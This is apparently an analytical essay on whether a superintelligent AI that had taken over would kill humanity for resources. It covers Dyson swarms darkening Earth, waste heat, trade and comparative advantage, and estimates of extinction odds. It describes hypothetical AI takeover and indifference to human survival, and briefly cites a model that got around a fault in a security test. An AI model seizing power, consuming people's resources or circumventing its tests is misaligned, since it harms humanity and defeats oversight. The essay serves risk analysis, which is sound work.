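A smaller amount of digging could come earlier and still be lethal. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might use the Earth's surface to build its first infrastructure for leaving the planet, such as swarms of chemical rockets or railguns (electric guns that could fire material into space). This would destroy human habitats and spoil the atmosphere. The project wouldn't need the whole Sun, and it might not need the Earth's whole surface either, so it is less clear that everyone would die.

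### Blocking the sunlight

The Sun is a far larger source of energy than anything on Earth. Its output is about two billion times the sunlight that reaches the planet and about 20 trillion times the power humanity now uses. An AI could collect this energy with a Dyson sphere, most plausibly a swarm of separate collectors orbiting the Sun.

The swarm would need a lot of material, but it wouldn't have to come from the Earth. A complete shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun has an area of 2.8 × 10^23 square metres. If the collectors averaged one kilogram per square metre, they would have a total mass of 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms, slightly less than the mass of Mercury. Collectors closer to the Sun would need less material. Taking Mercury apart would also require about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, less than a hundredth of the energy needed to take the Earth apart. The early collectors could power the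 mining of material for later ones.

People would die because the Earth would go dark. Plants would stop growing at once. The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre into space, and the air above a square metre of ground loses about 10^7 joules for every degree it cools. Without sunlight, air far from the sea would therefore cool by about 2 °C a day at first. The oceans hold much more heat and would slow the cooling near the coasts, but crops there would still fail in the dark.

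If a partly built swarm, spread evenly around the Sun, blocked 10% of its light, the Earth would cool by around 7 °C even before the spreading ice reflected more sunlight away. That is roughly the cooling of the last ice age. Some people would probably survive it, but the swarm would keep growing and block more light.

Turchin and Denkenberger describe such a scenario under the heading "AI ignores humanity". The AI moves its activities into space and at first leaves people to live much as they do now, perhaps with a guard to stop them from building a second AI. Later it shades the Earth with a Dyson sphere, or the exhaust from its starships exposes the planet to dangerous radiation. If people attacked the sphere, the AI would stop ignoring them and would probably sterilize the Earth. It would then be killing people to keep power, although they would have attacked only because its use of resources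 was about to deprive them of the Sun.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention star lifting in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, their online notes on the last part of the book's extinction story. In star lifting, an AI pulls hydrogen out of a star and fuses it in a reactor that captures almost all the energy. An AI that used the Sun for fuel this way would again leave the Earth with no sunlight or the wrong amount.

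Solar collectors on the ground could also kill people by leaving no land for crops. Turchin and Denkenberger mention an AI that covers the entire surface of the Earth with photovoltaic cells. The cells would receive about 5,000 times humanity's present energy use in sunlight, before conversion losses. This would require no rockets, and solar panels already exist.

### Overheating the surface

Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, and a planet can lose large amounts of heat only by radiating it into space. The article *Forget woke chatbots* quotes Yudkowsky as saying on the podcast Hard Fork that if an AI's fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense".

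A simple calculation gives the scale. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount, as a perfect radiator at 255 kelvin would. The power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If industry adds *w* watts per square metre, the radiating temperature has to rise to

*T* = 255 × (1 + *w*/240)^(1/4).

Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre.

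| Energy use compared with today | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming from this heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 100 times | 4 | 1 °C |
| 1,000 times | 39 | 10 °C |
| 6,000 times | 235 | 48 °C |

These figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real warming would probably be greater. Even without feedbacks, the average surface temperature in the last row would rise from about 15 °C to more than 60 °C, and ordinary farming would end well before that.

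Growth of this size isn't outlandish for an economy that builds itself. Ten doublings multiply energy use by about 1,000, and between twelve and thirteen multiply it by 6,000. If energy use doubled every year, the Earth would be 10 °C warmer in a decade. At 2% growth a year, which is closer to human experience, the same warming would take about 350 years.

The energy has to come from a source other than the sunlight that already reaches the Earth. Most of the electricity from a solar panel eventually becomes heat, but the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. Fusion, fission and power beamed from space all add new heat. The deuterium in the oceans could supply the energy use in the last row of the table for about four million years, so fuel wouldn't be the limit.

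In the ending of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI boils the oceans as coolant. Warming all the seawater to boiling point and turning it into steam would absorb about 3.7 × 10^27 joules. Boiling the oceans would take about a thousand years at the rate in the last row of the table, so an AI would need this much coolant only if it were releasing energy far faster. Boiling also stores heat without removing it from the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares connect the scene with "ecophagy", a word the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas coined for self-replicating machines consuming a planet's ecosystems.

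An AI might not let things get this hot. Computers work less well when they can't shed heat, so once the Earth's surface reached a certain temperature limit, the AI would have a good reason to put any further industry in space. But it would choose that limit to suit its machines, and many of today's chips can run at 80 °C, so there is no reason to expect that wheat could grow at the temperature it chose.

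### Richer sources than people

The obvious objection is that an AI could find far more material and fuel elsewhere, so it seems strange that it would bother with a planet full of people. The asteroid belt has about six billion times the mass of all human bodies, and the Sun has 333,000 times the mass of the Earth.

Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, so the Sun's greater energy is no reason to leave the biosphere alone. Harvesting the biosphere is worthwhile if it yields more energy than the harvesting uses. It almost certainly does, since people already get more energy from burning wood than they spend gathering it.

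His test ignores what else the machines could be doing. A machine cutting down a forest can't build a solar collector at the same time, and an AI whose equipment doubled every year would lose a lot by putting machines on a less profitable job early, so it would do the most profitable jobs first. This gives an indifferent AI a reason to leave some people alone for a while, particularly those in hard-to-reach places, but once it had run out of better uses for its machines, it would take the forest too.

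Turchin and Denkenberger think that killing people directly for their atoms is "less likely than was previously thought", because living humans could benefit an AI in many ways. They add that preserving people's whole way of life, and with it the whole planet, would take more of the AI's resources than keeping some people alive.

Soares argues that being useful wouldn't save people, because an AI would take them apart once it could turn their atoms into something more useful to it. People haven't replaced cows with something better made from the same material partly because they don't yet know how, and he expects the number of cows to fall if laboratories learn to grow meat. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and horses remain because some people like them. Soares's argument seems right for an AI that is strictly indifferent to people. Christiano disputes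 premise 2 rather than the point about usefulness when he replies that AIs might care about people a little.

The Earth might also have ores that asteroids lack. Turchin and Denkenberger note that water, life, volcanoes and the movement of continents have concentrated many otherwise rare elements in them. They think asteroid mining would be good for only some elements, such as gold, so large projects in space might require dismantling the Earth for its chemicals. They also say that the Earth's mass is about half that of the other rocky planets combined. It actually slightly outweighs Mercury, Venus and Mars together, which helps their case.

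I don't think ores would matter much to an AI with this much power, though. They matter to human miners because separating a rare element from ordinary rock takes so much energy. An AI that had most of the Sun's output would have enough energy to process ordinary rock from Mercury or the Moon. Ores would be most valuable early, when energy was scarce and the AI's industry was still on Earth, and mining them wouldn't require taking the planet apart.

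Pointing to the Sun undermines the objection, because the more the AI prefers the Sun to anything on Earth, the more likely it is to build collectors that leave the Earth in the dark. The AI would leave people's food supply alone only if it were permanently content with asteroids.

### Whether the technology is possible

Some people doubt that any amount of intelligence could produce the machines in these stories. A superintelligence would still be bound by the laws of thermodynamics, and swarms of tiny robots that can take apart anything they touch may be impossible, or may work only slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every technology in the ending of their book is speculative. They think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics than which machines it would use.

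Doubt about molecular nanotechnology weakens the atoms remark most, because the remark was originally about an AI that had this technology. Without it, people would be about the hardest source of atoms on the planet to use, since they run away and fight back. Solar panels, reactors and harvesting machines don't need such a breakthrough. A swarm of collectors around the Sun would take a bigger advance than those machines but a smaller one than nanotechnology. It needs factories in space that can build more factories, which no one has built, but each collector could be little more than a mirror or a thin solar panel.

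Speed is a more serious problem for the swarm. Suppose the AI starts with a million tonnes of equipment in space, which builds its own weight in new equipment every year. Reaching 2.8 × 10^23 kilograms would take 48 doublings, or about 48 years. If each doubling took ten years, it would take about 480 years. Under Redwood Research's definition, a takeover causes extinction only if everyone is dead within 300 years, so extinction caused by the slower swarm might not count.

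Even if the AI built the swarm slowly, the Earth would eventually go dark. Under Premise 1, the AI has effectively all power over what happens on Earth, so people couldn't use the extra centuries to stop it. They could perhaps prepare to grow food under lamps powered by nuclear reactors, but only if the AI had no use for the uranium or the land. The delay would matter a great deal to everyone alive today, but it would have much less effect on whether humanity survived in the long run.

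### Energy before atoms

The argument that a superintelligence would destroy humanity for resources rests mainly on its blocking the sunlight. A swarm of collectors around the Sun would give the AI more energy than anything else within light-years, and could block the Earth's sunlight even if the AI wanted nothing from the Earth. The AI would have a reason to build the swarm for almost any goal that more energy would serve. Overheating might well kill people first, because it takes about a dozen doublings of industry on the ground, while a swarm takes dozens in space. But overheating depends on the AI keeping its industry on Earth, which sheds heat poorly. The biosphere is worth using only early on, and the AI can't extract the planet's interior until it has captured the Sun's energy.

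This supports premises 3 and 4, since the resource is very valuable and people can't live without it. It also means that people's survival depends mostly on the sunlight that falls on the Earth, less than a billionth of the Sun's total, and not on whether the AI has a use for their atoms.

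## The hole in the Dyson sphere

An AI could build a Dyson sphere and still keep the Earth alive by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach it. Some people who favour rapid AI development go further and argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth and would leave it alone. Yudkowsky replies to them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He agrees that the gap would lose the AI almost none of the Sun's energy, but he thinks an indifferent AI would refuse to give up even that much.

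### The price of the gap

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance *d* it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth has a radius *R* and catches the light that would fall on a disc with an area of π*R*². Its share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² = (6.38 × 10^6 m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10^11 m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10.

Yudkowsky applies this share to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, head of the luxury-goods company LVMH. He puts the fortune at $170 billion, so the share comes to about $77. Arnault could send $77 to any stranger who asked and never notice the loss, but strangers can't count on getting it.

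The gap would have to let through more sunlight than the Earth receives. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so people would see all of it only through a gap that was also much wider than the Earth. In a shell halfway to the Sun, the gap would need a radius of about 350,000 kilometres and would let through between five and six millionths of the Sun's light. The same share of Arnault's wealth is about $900,000. The AI could reduce this loss by placing more collectors outside the shell to catch the light that missed the Earth.

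The AI would also have to deal with heat, as a reader pointed out in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. Collectors inside the Earth's orbit would eventually radiate the energy they captured as infrared, and about as much of it would reach the Earth as sunlight does now. With the gap as well, the Earth would receive roughly twice its present energy and warm by around 50 °C. The AI would need to aim the heat elsewhere or shield the planet from it. (Without a gap, the same heat might keep a dark Earth from freezing, but crops would still die.)

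Living human bodies need much less energy than this. A person runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky uses this figure to argue that the size of the solar system is irrelevant. An AI could keep people alive on a small part of one planet's sunlight if it wanted to, but if it gave their survival no weight, it would have a better use for that energy, however much it already had.

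One reader objected that Arnault turns down strangers because there are so many of them. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost about $620 billion, more than three times his fortune. But there is only one Earth, and the reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. The writer Gwern replied that humanity would be one of many claimants, including other species and earlier generations of AI, and that there would be no obvious reason to put it first.

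Both are discussing an AI that is somewhat charitable. Arnault would save the aliens because he cares at least slightly about such things, and another reader noted that he has given large sums to charity. Whether an AI would care even that much is separate from the question of size. The comparison with Arnault was meant to be narrow, and it holds for an agent that gives people exactly zero weight, because such an agent has no reason to save them, however few resources it would take.

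### An AI satisfied with little

All of this assumes that at least one AI would want the Sun's entire output. If every superintelligence wanted only a few gigawatts, none would build a Dyson sphere, and the question of leaving a gap would not arise.

Yudkowsky gives a simple commercial reason to doubt this and a more technical one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another, because AI companies want systems that can cure cancer and do new engineering. His technical argument is that training an AI on harder and harder problems also makes it more tenacious. He cites a security test in which an OpenAI model got around a fault in the test instead of giving up. He also points to the chess program Stockfish, which plays to keep every pawn. Someone could write a version that gave away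 a pawn when a win was certain, but it would be no simpler to build.

A reader answered with the example of HexHex, a program that learned to play the board game Hex. Its training rewarded a high probability of winning but gave no bonus for winning quickly, and it often prolonged games it had already won. Its developers tried to penalize long wins, but this either had no effect or made the program play worse. So skill doesn't automatically make a player tenacious, and a strong player can stop pressing its advantage when more effort would gain it nothing.

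That is only mild comfort, because HexHex had no preference for dawdling either. An AI that got nothing from extra sunlight would have no reason either to take it or to leave it for the Earth. Its choice would depend on minor features of its planning.

The technical argument concerns satisficers, agents that accept any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. Suppose an AI wants a modest supply of paperclips and accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing them. Running one small factory gives a 99.5% chance. Building a second AI that tries to maximize the chance, and handing it the whole job, gives 99.9%. Both plans pass, and the rule doesn't favour the small factory. A lazy AI might prefer to build the helper, because the helper would do all the work. Yudkowsky's term for this is that satisficing isn't "reflectively stable", meaning that a satisficer could turn itself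 into another kind of agent, or build one, without violating its own standard.

This shows that a satisficer might build a maximizer, not that it would. If an AI's goal explicitly penalized large effects on the world, the helper would fail the test. Yudkowsky thinks training is unlikely to produce such a goal. He expects training to leave an AI with a messy collection of perhaps a hundred wants, and the AI would build the sphere if more energy could always serve even one of them a little better. He offers no experiment that measures how often training produces wants without limits.

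His better point is that contented AIs wouldn't keep another AI from growing just by existing, as people who stop working after they earn a million dollars don't prevent others from becoming billionaires. Unless the others stopped it, an AI that started with one gigawatt and doubled its power supply every year would reach the Sun's full output in about 58 years.

However, an AI that was content with little might take over and prevent anyone from building one that wanted more. Competition would then no longer favor AIs that want more. But an AI that wanted little would have less reason to take over, so the AIs that did would probably want more than average. This makes it plausible that some AI would want all the sunlight, but that assumption is a forecast about what companies will build and which systems will win, and it doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

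### Whether people could pay for the sunlight

If the AI won't give the sunlight away, people might offer it something in return. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. That wouldn't work even if Arnault would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from the cookie, because he can buy one for less elsewhere.

The usual answer relies on the economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the gains depend on how much of one good each must give up to make another. Suppose an AI's factory and a human village can each spend the day making computer chips, bricks, or some of both.

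| | Chips in a full day | Bricks in a full day | Chips given up for each brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's factory | 1,000 | 500 | 2 |
| Village | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI's factory is a thousand times better than the village at making chips and 50 times better at making bricks. If the AI needs ten bricks a day, making them itself would take a fiftieth of the day, enough time to make 20 chips. If it instead gives the village five chips for the bricks, it ends the day with 995 chips instead of 980, and the village ends with five chips instead of the one it could have made. Both are better off if they trade the bricks for any amount between one chip and 20.

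The example leaves out the land and sunlight the villagers need to grow food, which the AI could also use. Suppose these would let it make 50 extra chips a day. If it takes the land and makes its own ten bricks, it ends the day with 1,000 + 50 − 20 = 1,030 chips. That is more than it would have by trading, or even by receiving the bricks as a gift, which would leave it with 1,000. The village still has a comparative advantage in bricks, and the AI would still gain by trading for them, but it would gain more by taking the land.

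*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Ricardo assumed both sides could refuse to trade and support themselves instead. It imagines a dictator of England who conquers Portugal, Ricardo's other country, and orders its people to make wine. The dictator would still want an efficient division of labour, but the theory no longer guarantees that the Portuguese gain anything from it, because their alternative is now death rather than self-sufficiency.

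### What happened to the horses

The history of working horses offers evidence for both sides. A horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, so some observers expected that far fewer horses would be needed. Instead, cheaper transport created more traffic. Railways then put long-distance coaches out of business, but horses were still needed to carry goods and passengers to and from the stations. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

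The petrol engine was different because it could eventually replace horses at almost everything. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Slaughter accounted for 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 and about 49% in 1956. Most of the slaughtered animals became food for dogs and cats.

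Horses kept a comparative advantage throughout. In an example from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles of freight, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up less freight for each acre it ploughs, so a farmer who owns both should plough with the horse and free the tractor to haul ten more ton-miles. But if those ten ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but that didn't save the horses, because they also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time.

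Economists have good reasons to resist comparing people to horses. Technology has so far created new work for people as fast as it destroyed the old, and people can learn new trades, own property and vote, which horses could not. These are reasons for optimism about an economy that humans run, but they help much less under premise 1, because property and votes protect people only if whoever is stronger respects them.

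Wages could fall below subsistence even without a takeover. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, sets out how in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In his model, output depends on labour *L*, capital *K* and a fixed supply of land *W*:

*Y* = *AL*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

*A* stands for the level of technology, and the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AIs can do any human job, building more of them has the same effect as adding workers. If labour and capital grow by a factor of *x* while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of *x*^−*c*. With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion halves wages unless better technology offsets this. Barnett expects improvements in technology to outweigh the effect for a while, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three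 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

He adds that this needn't make anyone starve, since people could live on dividends, government payments or charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the same case more optimistically in *Life after work*, and expect most people to become vastly better off as their wages collapse. But an investor can live on dividends only as long as the people or machines that control the company keep paying them. An indifferent AI with all the power would pay them only if it gained something by doing so.

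### Thompson's case for a self-interested AI

The economist Henry Thompson thinks it often would. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, which he revised in June 2026, he assumes that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. He then weakens humanity's position in steps, asking at each one whether the AI would take everything. In his example, the AI wants zinc and people have it.

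At first, people can still punish theft. The AI decides whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people decide whether to punish it. Unpunished theft is worth *S* to the AI, trade is worth *E*, and punished theft is worth −*P*, with *S* > *E* > −*P*. The AI expects punishment only if punishing the theft would leave people better off than letting it go. It trades if it expects punishment and steals otherwise.

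In the next case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs are just as strong, and people can move to their territory. The game repeats forever. If the AI takes everything, it gets *S* once and people leave for good, after which it collects only a smaller amount *s* each period. If it skims a moderate share, *T*, people stay and it collects *T* every period. Thompson ranks these payoffs *S* > *T* > *s* > *E*, so the AI never trades. For people, trade would be best, followed by skimming, then moving to a rival, and finally staying while the AI takes everything.

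The AI's choice depends on its patience. Let δ be the value it places today on a payoff of 1 in the next period. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With payoffs of *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78.

In the third step, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a secure dictator has an "encompassing interest" in how productive his subjects are. An AI that took all the zinc would leave people with no reason to mine more, so its later takings would again fall to *s*. Whether it taxes people or robs them depends on the same inequality. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet the condition for taxing easily, because software has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in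 the future. He suggests that such an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax to encourage people to produce more. Because this restraint depends on caring about the future, he thinks it could be a mistake to design AIs that care only about the short term.

In the last and most pessimistic step, the AI has only one chance to take from people, so it has no interest in their future output. People can respond by producing only what they need to live. The AI's payoffs are *S* for stealing a large stock, *E* for trade, *I* for ignoring people and *s* for stealing what little they have at subsistence, with *S* > *E* > *I* > *s*. Since the AI does better by ignoring people at subsistence than by stealing from them, it either leaves them alone or pays them in advance for zinc they haven't yet mined. It pays in advance if β, its discount factor for the delay, is at least *I*/*E*. People deliver what they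 promised because otherwise the AI would come back and take what they have. Thompson adapted this step from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

| Situation | The AI's payoffs, highest first | When it stops short of taking everything |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | *S* > *E* > −*P* | Punishment costs people less than theft does |
| People can move to a rival AI | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* |
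| One AI rules everyone | *S* > *T* > *s* > *E* | δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T* |
| The AI has one chance to take | *S* > *E* > *I* > *s* | People produce only what they need; it pays in advance if β ≥ *I*/*E* |

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, requires three conditions at once: people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient. He acknowledges that the alternatives can also be bad. An AI with an encompassing interest in human output might enslave people, which would disempower humanity without making it extinct. He expects such an AI to feed and educate people and give them medical care, because healthy workers produce more.

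### When the land is worth more than the people

Thompson's model is a good argument against one version of the fear, in which a superintelligence robs people simply because it can. A patient AI wouldn't ruin the people whose work it lived on. But Thompson assumes that nothing better replaces them. After the AI takes everything, its income falls to *s*, which Thompson sets below *T*.

Under the resource-use argument, this is false. The AI takes the zinc and then uses the land, matter and sunlight that people were living on. Call its income from that use *R*. If *R* is greater than *s*, it replaces *s* in the inequality, and the AI spares people only if δ(*S* − *R*) ≥ *S* − *T*. With *S* still at 100, *T* at 30 and *R* at 50, δ would have to be at least 70/50, or 1.4. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so no amount of patience will save people in this case. Patience makes things worse, because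 a patient AI gives more weight to the later periods in which it would collect 50 instead of 30.

Competition between AIs doesn't protect people either if every AI can make the same substitution. An AI would compete to attract people only if their work was worth more to it than the space they occupied. Trade on credit has a similar weakness, because people can withhold zinc they haven't mined but can't withhold sunlight. Thompson assumes that stealing from people at subsistence isn't worth the effort. That is reasonable if all they have is a little zinc, but even a village that produces nothing for sale occupies land.

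Thompson uses comparative advantage to explain why a superintelligence would value human output at all. The AI might be better at mining zinc, but it would leave the mining to people if its computing power were worth more in interstellar engineering. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies the same reasoning to radiologists, who could keep the tasks that need the most context while the AI's computers read thousands of other scans. Both arguments establish that human work would have some value, but it would protect people only if it were worth more than their upkeep.

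*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives an upper limit on that value. In its model of an economy where AI can do every job, any piece of work takes either one unit of human labour or α units of computing. Nobody would pay more for that unit of labour than α units of computing cost, because computers could do the same work. Some work stays with people, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. Wages remain above zero, while labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero as computing grows.

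Restrepo also finds that total wages end up at least as high as before the AI arrived, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. He notes that this doesn't hold if the economy also depends on other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because people would own some of both. In the Dyson sphere case, people's zone is the Earth, the scarce resource is its sunlight, and they can't enforce their ownership of it.

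The sunlight that reaches the Earth comes to about 22 megawatts for each of 8 billion people. If solar panels could turn 20% of it into electricity, an AI that left the Earth its sunlight would give up more than four megawatts per person. It could keep people alive with less power by growing their food under lamps. If 2% of the lamps' electricity ended up as food energy, feeding each person would take about five kilowatts. With perfectly efficient food production, it would take about 100 watts.

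| How the AI keeps one person alive | Electricity it gives up |
|---|---|
| Leaves the Earth all its sunlight | More than 4 megawatts |
| Grows food under lamps | About 5 kilowatts |
| Makes food with no losses | 100 watts |

People's work would be worth the sunlight lost through the gap in the Dyson sphere only if the AI needed more than four megawatts to do what an average person does. That seems very unlikely. A high-end AI chip today draws about one kilowatt, so four megawatts would run about 4,000 of them. Even if replacing a person took 100 of these chips and a few robots, an AI that took the sunlight would have most of the four megawatts left over.

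The options that use less power give people a better chance, but not a good one. To justify growing their food under lamps, people would have to do more valuable work than machinery designed by a superintelligence could do with the same five kilowatts. A commenter on *What about the horses* argues that an AI could do better work than a person even on the same 100 watts. This is less certain, because the brain uses only about 20 watts and is very efficient compared with current computers. Epoch AI points out, though, that an AI with hardware no more efficient than a brain would still get more done per watt, because it wouldn't get tired or lose concentration. In any case, an AI that grew food for people under lamps only because their work was worth the power would have let the rest of the living world die.

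The size of the solar system doesn't change this test. An AI with the whole Sun might put a very low value on a few more megawatts and sell the Earth its sunlight cheaply, but cheap energy also makes it cheaper to replace human work with machines, which lowers what people can earn. If the price of sunlight and the cost of replacing human work both depend mainly on the cost of energy, they fall together, and people are no more able to afford the sunlight than before.

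Human work would probably be worth the resources needed to support people in an earlier period, when an AI had just taken over. The AI would depend on power stations, mines and chip factories that people know how to run, and it wouldn't yet have the robots to replace them. Thompson's reasoning would then apply almost as he wrote it, and people's usefulness could protect them for years or decades. The protection would end when the AI's own industry could do the work with fewer resources than it takes to support the people. After that, the remaining jobs might be like those horses still have, such as racing and pony rides, where the customer specifically wants a horse. An AI would need some special interest in people to create such jobs for them.

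Thompson considers an AI that no longer needs anything from people but harms them by accident, much as a factory harms its neighbours with smoke. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they might not be able to pay enough, because the bribe would have to be worth more to the AI than the Earth's sunlight, which carries about 8,500 times as much power as humanity now uses.

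People could also try to ensure that an AI would lose something by taking the sunlight. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Barnett argued that an AI would gain so little by killing everyone that even a small loss could outweigh the benefit. The United States could easily conquer Costa Rica, but it has no good reason to. An AI that attacked people would have to overcome their resistance and whatever laws still protected them, and it might lose the trust of other AIs. Others replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone with almost no loss to itself.

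Barnett's argument is strong against an AI that wants people only for their atoms, but weaker against one that wants their sunlight. The gain would be a tiny share of the AI's income but enormous by human standards, and the AI could take it by building collectors in space, without attacking anyone on the ground. People's resistance would also harm it less as its industry grew. Losing the trust of other AIs might still do it serious harm however strong it became, but that harm would depend on what the other AIs thought of it, not on anything people could produce.

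## An AI with a very small wish to keep humans alive

An AI that gives human survival zero weight won't leave the Earth its sunlight, however little it would lose by doing so. Slight care, meaning a very small positive weight on human survival, could change that, depending on how much the AI would have to give up to keep people alive and how much it is willing to give up.

In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano argued that even a tiny preference about people, for or against them, would matter more to an AI than the resources it would gain by killing everyone. He estimated that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and Christiano pointed out that humanity would spend more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods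 that people are fairly sure don't exist. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance closer to 50% than to 99%.

The researcher Carl Shulman agreed with almost all of this. Soares had argued that taking people apart would be easier than stopping them from building a rival superintelligence. Shulman answered that an AI could post several superintelligent guards for each person, and that running them would take little energy compared with feeding the person. He also objected that a warning of near-certain death would mislead people if the real chance was 50%, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies.

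Soares replied that he had been writing only about complete indifference. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans. But he thought such an AI might replace people with an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing them. So he and Christiano disagree more about what an AI would care about than about whether it would care slightly.

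### The price of a delay

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, thinks the main drawback for an AI of keeping people alive is the delay. The AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, then move everyone into them and carry on wrecking the planet outside. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. To keep the Earth itself intact, the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space, which he expects would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one. Christiano guesses that the delay from keeping the Earth livable would be closer to a month than a year.

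A delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region anyone starting from the Earth today could affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. A probe that leaves a year later can reach about one light year less far. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the share lost each year is about

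3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−10,

or one part in 5.5 billion. This is close to the figure that Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, gives for the annual loss, about one part in five billion. Slower probes would reach a smaller region but lose about the same share of it.

The region contains at least 10^21 stars, which gives the following costs.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
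|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.5 × 10^−11 | 15 billion |
| One year | 1.8 × 10^−10 | 180 billion |
| Three years | 5.5 × 10^−10 | 550 billion |

Greenblatt's estimate of less than a billionth therefore holds even for a three-year delay, but only by a factor of about two. The calculation doesn't test his guesses about the delay's length, and nobody has modelled the engineering in enough detail to do that.

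An intergalactic AI that left people the whole Sun forever would give up one star out of 10^21. It would lose as much as 15 billion Suns from a month's delay, so the sunlight lost through a gap in a Dyson sphere would hardly matter by comparison.

The share would also be small for an AI that never left the solar system. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so the AI would lose about 2 × 10^−10 of the Sun's remaining output by waiting a year. The sunlight that falls on the Earth is another 4.5 × 10^−10. The total is less than a billionth, provided the AI can catch the light that passes through the gap and misses the Earth.

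### How the estimate reaches 25%

Greenblatt combined these costs with guesses about what AIs would want after a takeover.

| Event | Greenblatt's guess |
|---|---|
| AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive | 85% |
| A small motivation exists but isn't enough | 20% |
| AIs have a large motivation, worth more than a thousandth of their resources | 30% |
| Industrial expansion kills a large share of people | 25% |
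| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead kill everyone | 4% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% |

Multiplying the first two guesses gives 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. AIs with a large motivation would probably overcome whatever made a small one insufficient, so he lowers the chance that the motivation isn't enough from 20% to 15%, which raises the result to 72%. He adds a little more because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, and in more than half of those cases it kills everyone.

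Adding the other two causes of extinction gives his total of roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half.

The 85% at the start includes motives from outside the AI, such as a trade with aliens who want humanity to survive. In a later comment, Greenblatt gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, apart from any trade, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on human survival. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would give them sufficient reason to do so, if they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for a different outcome.

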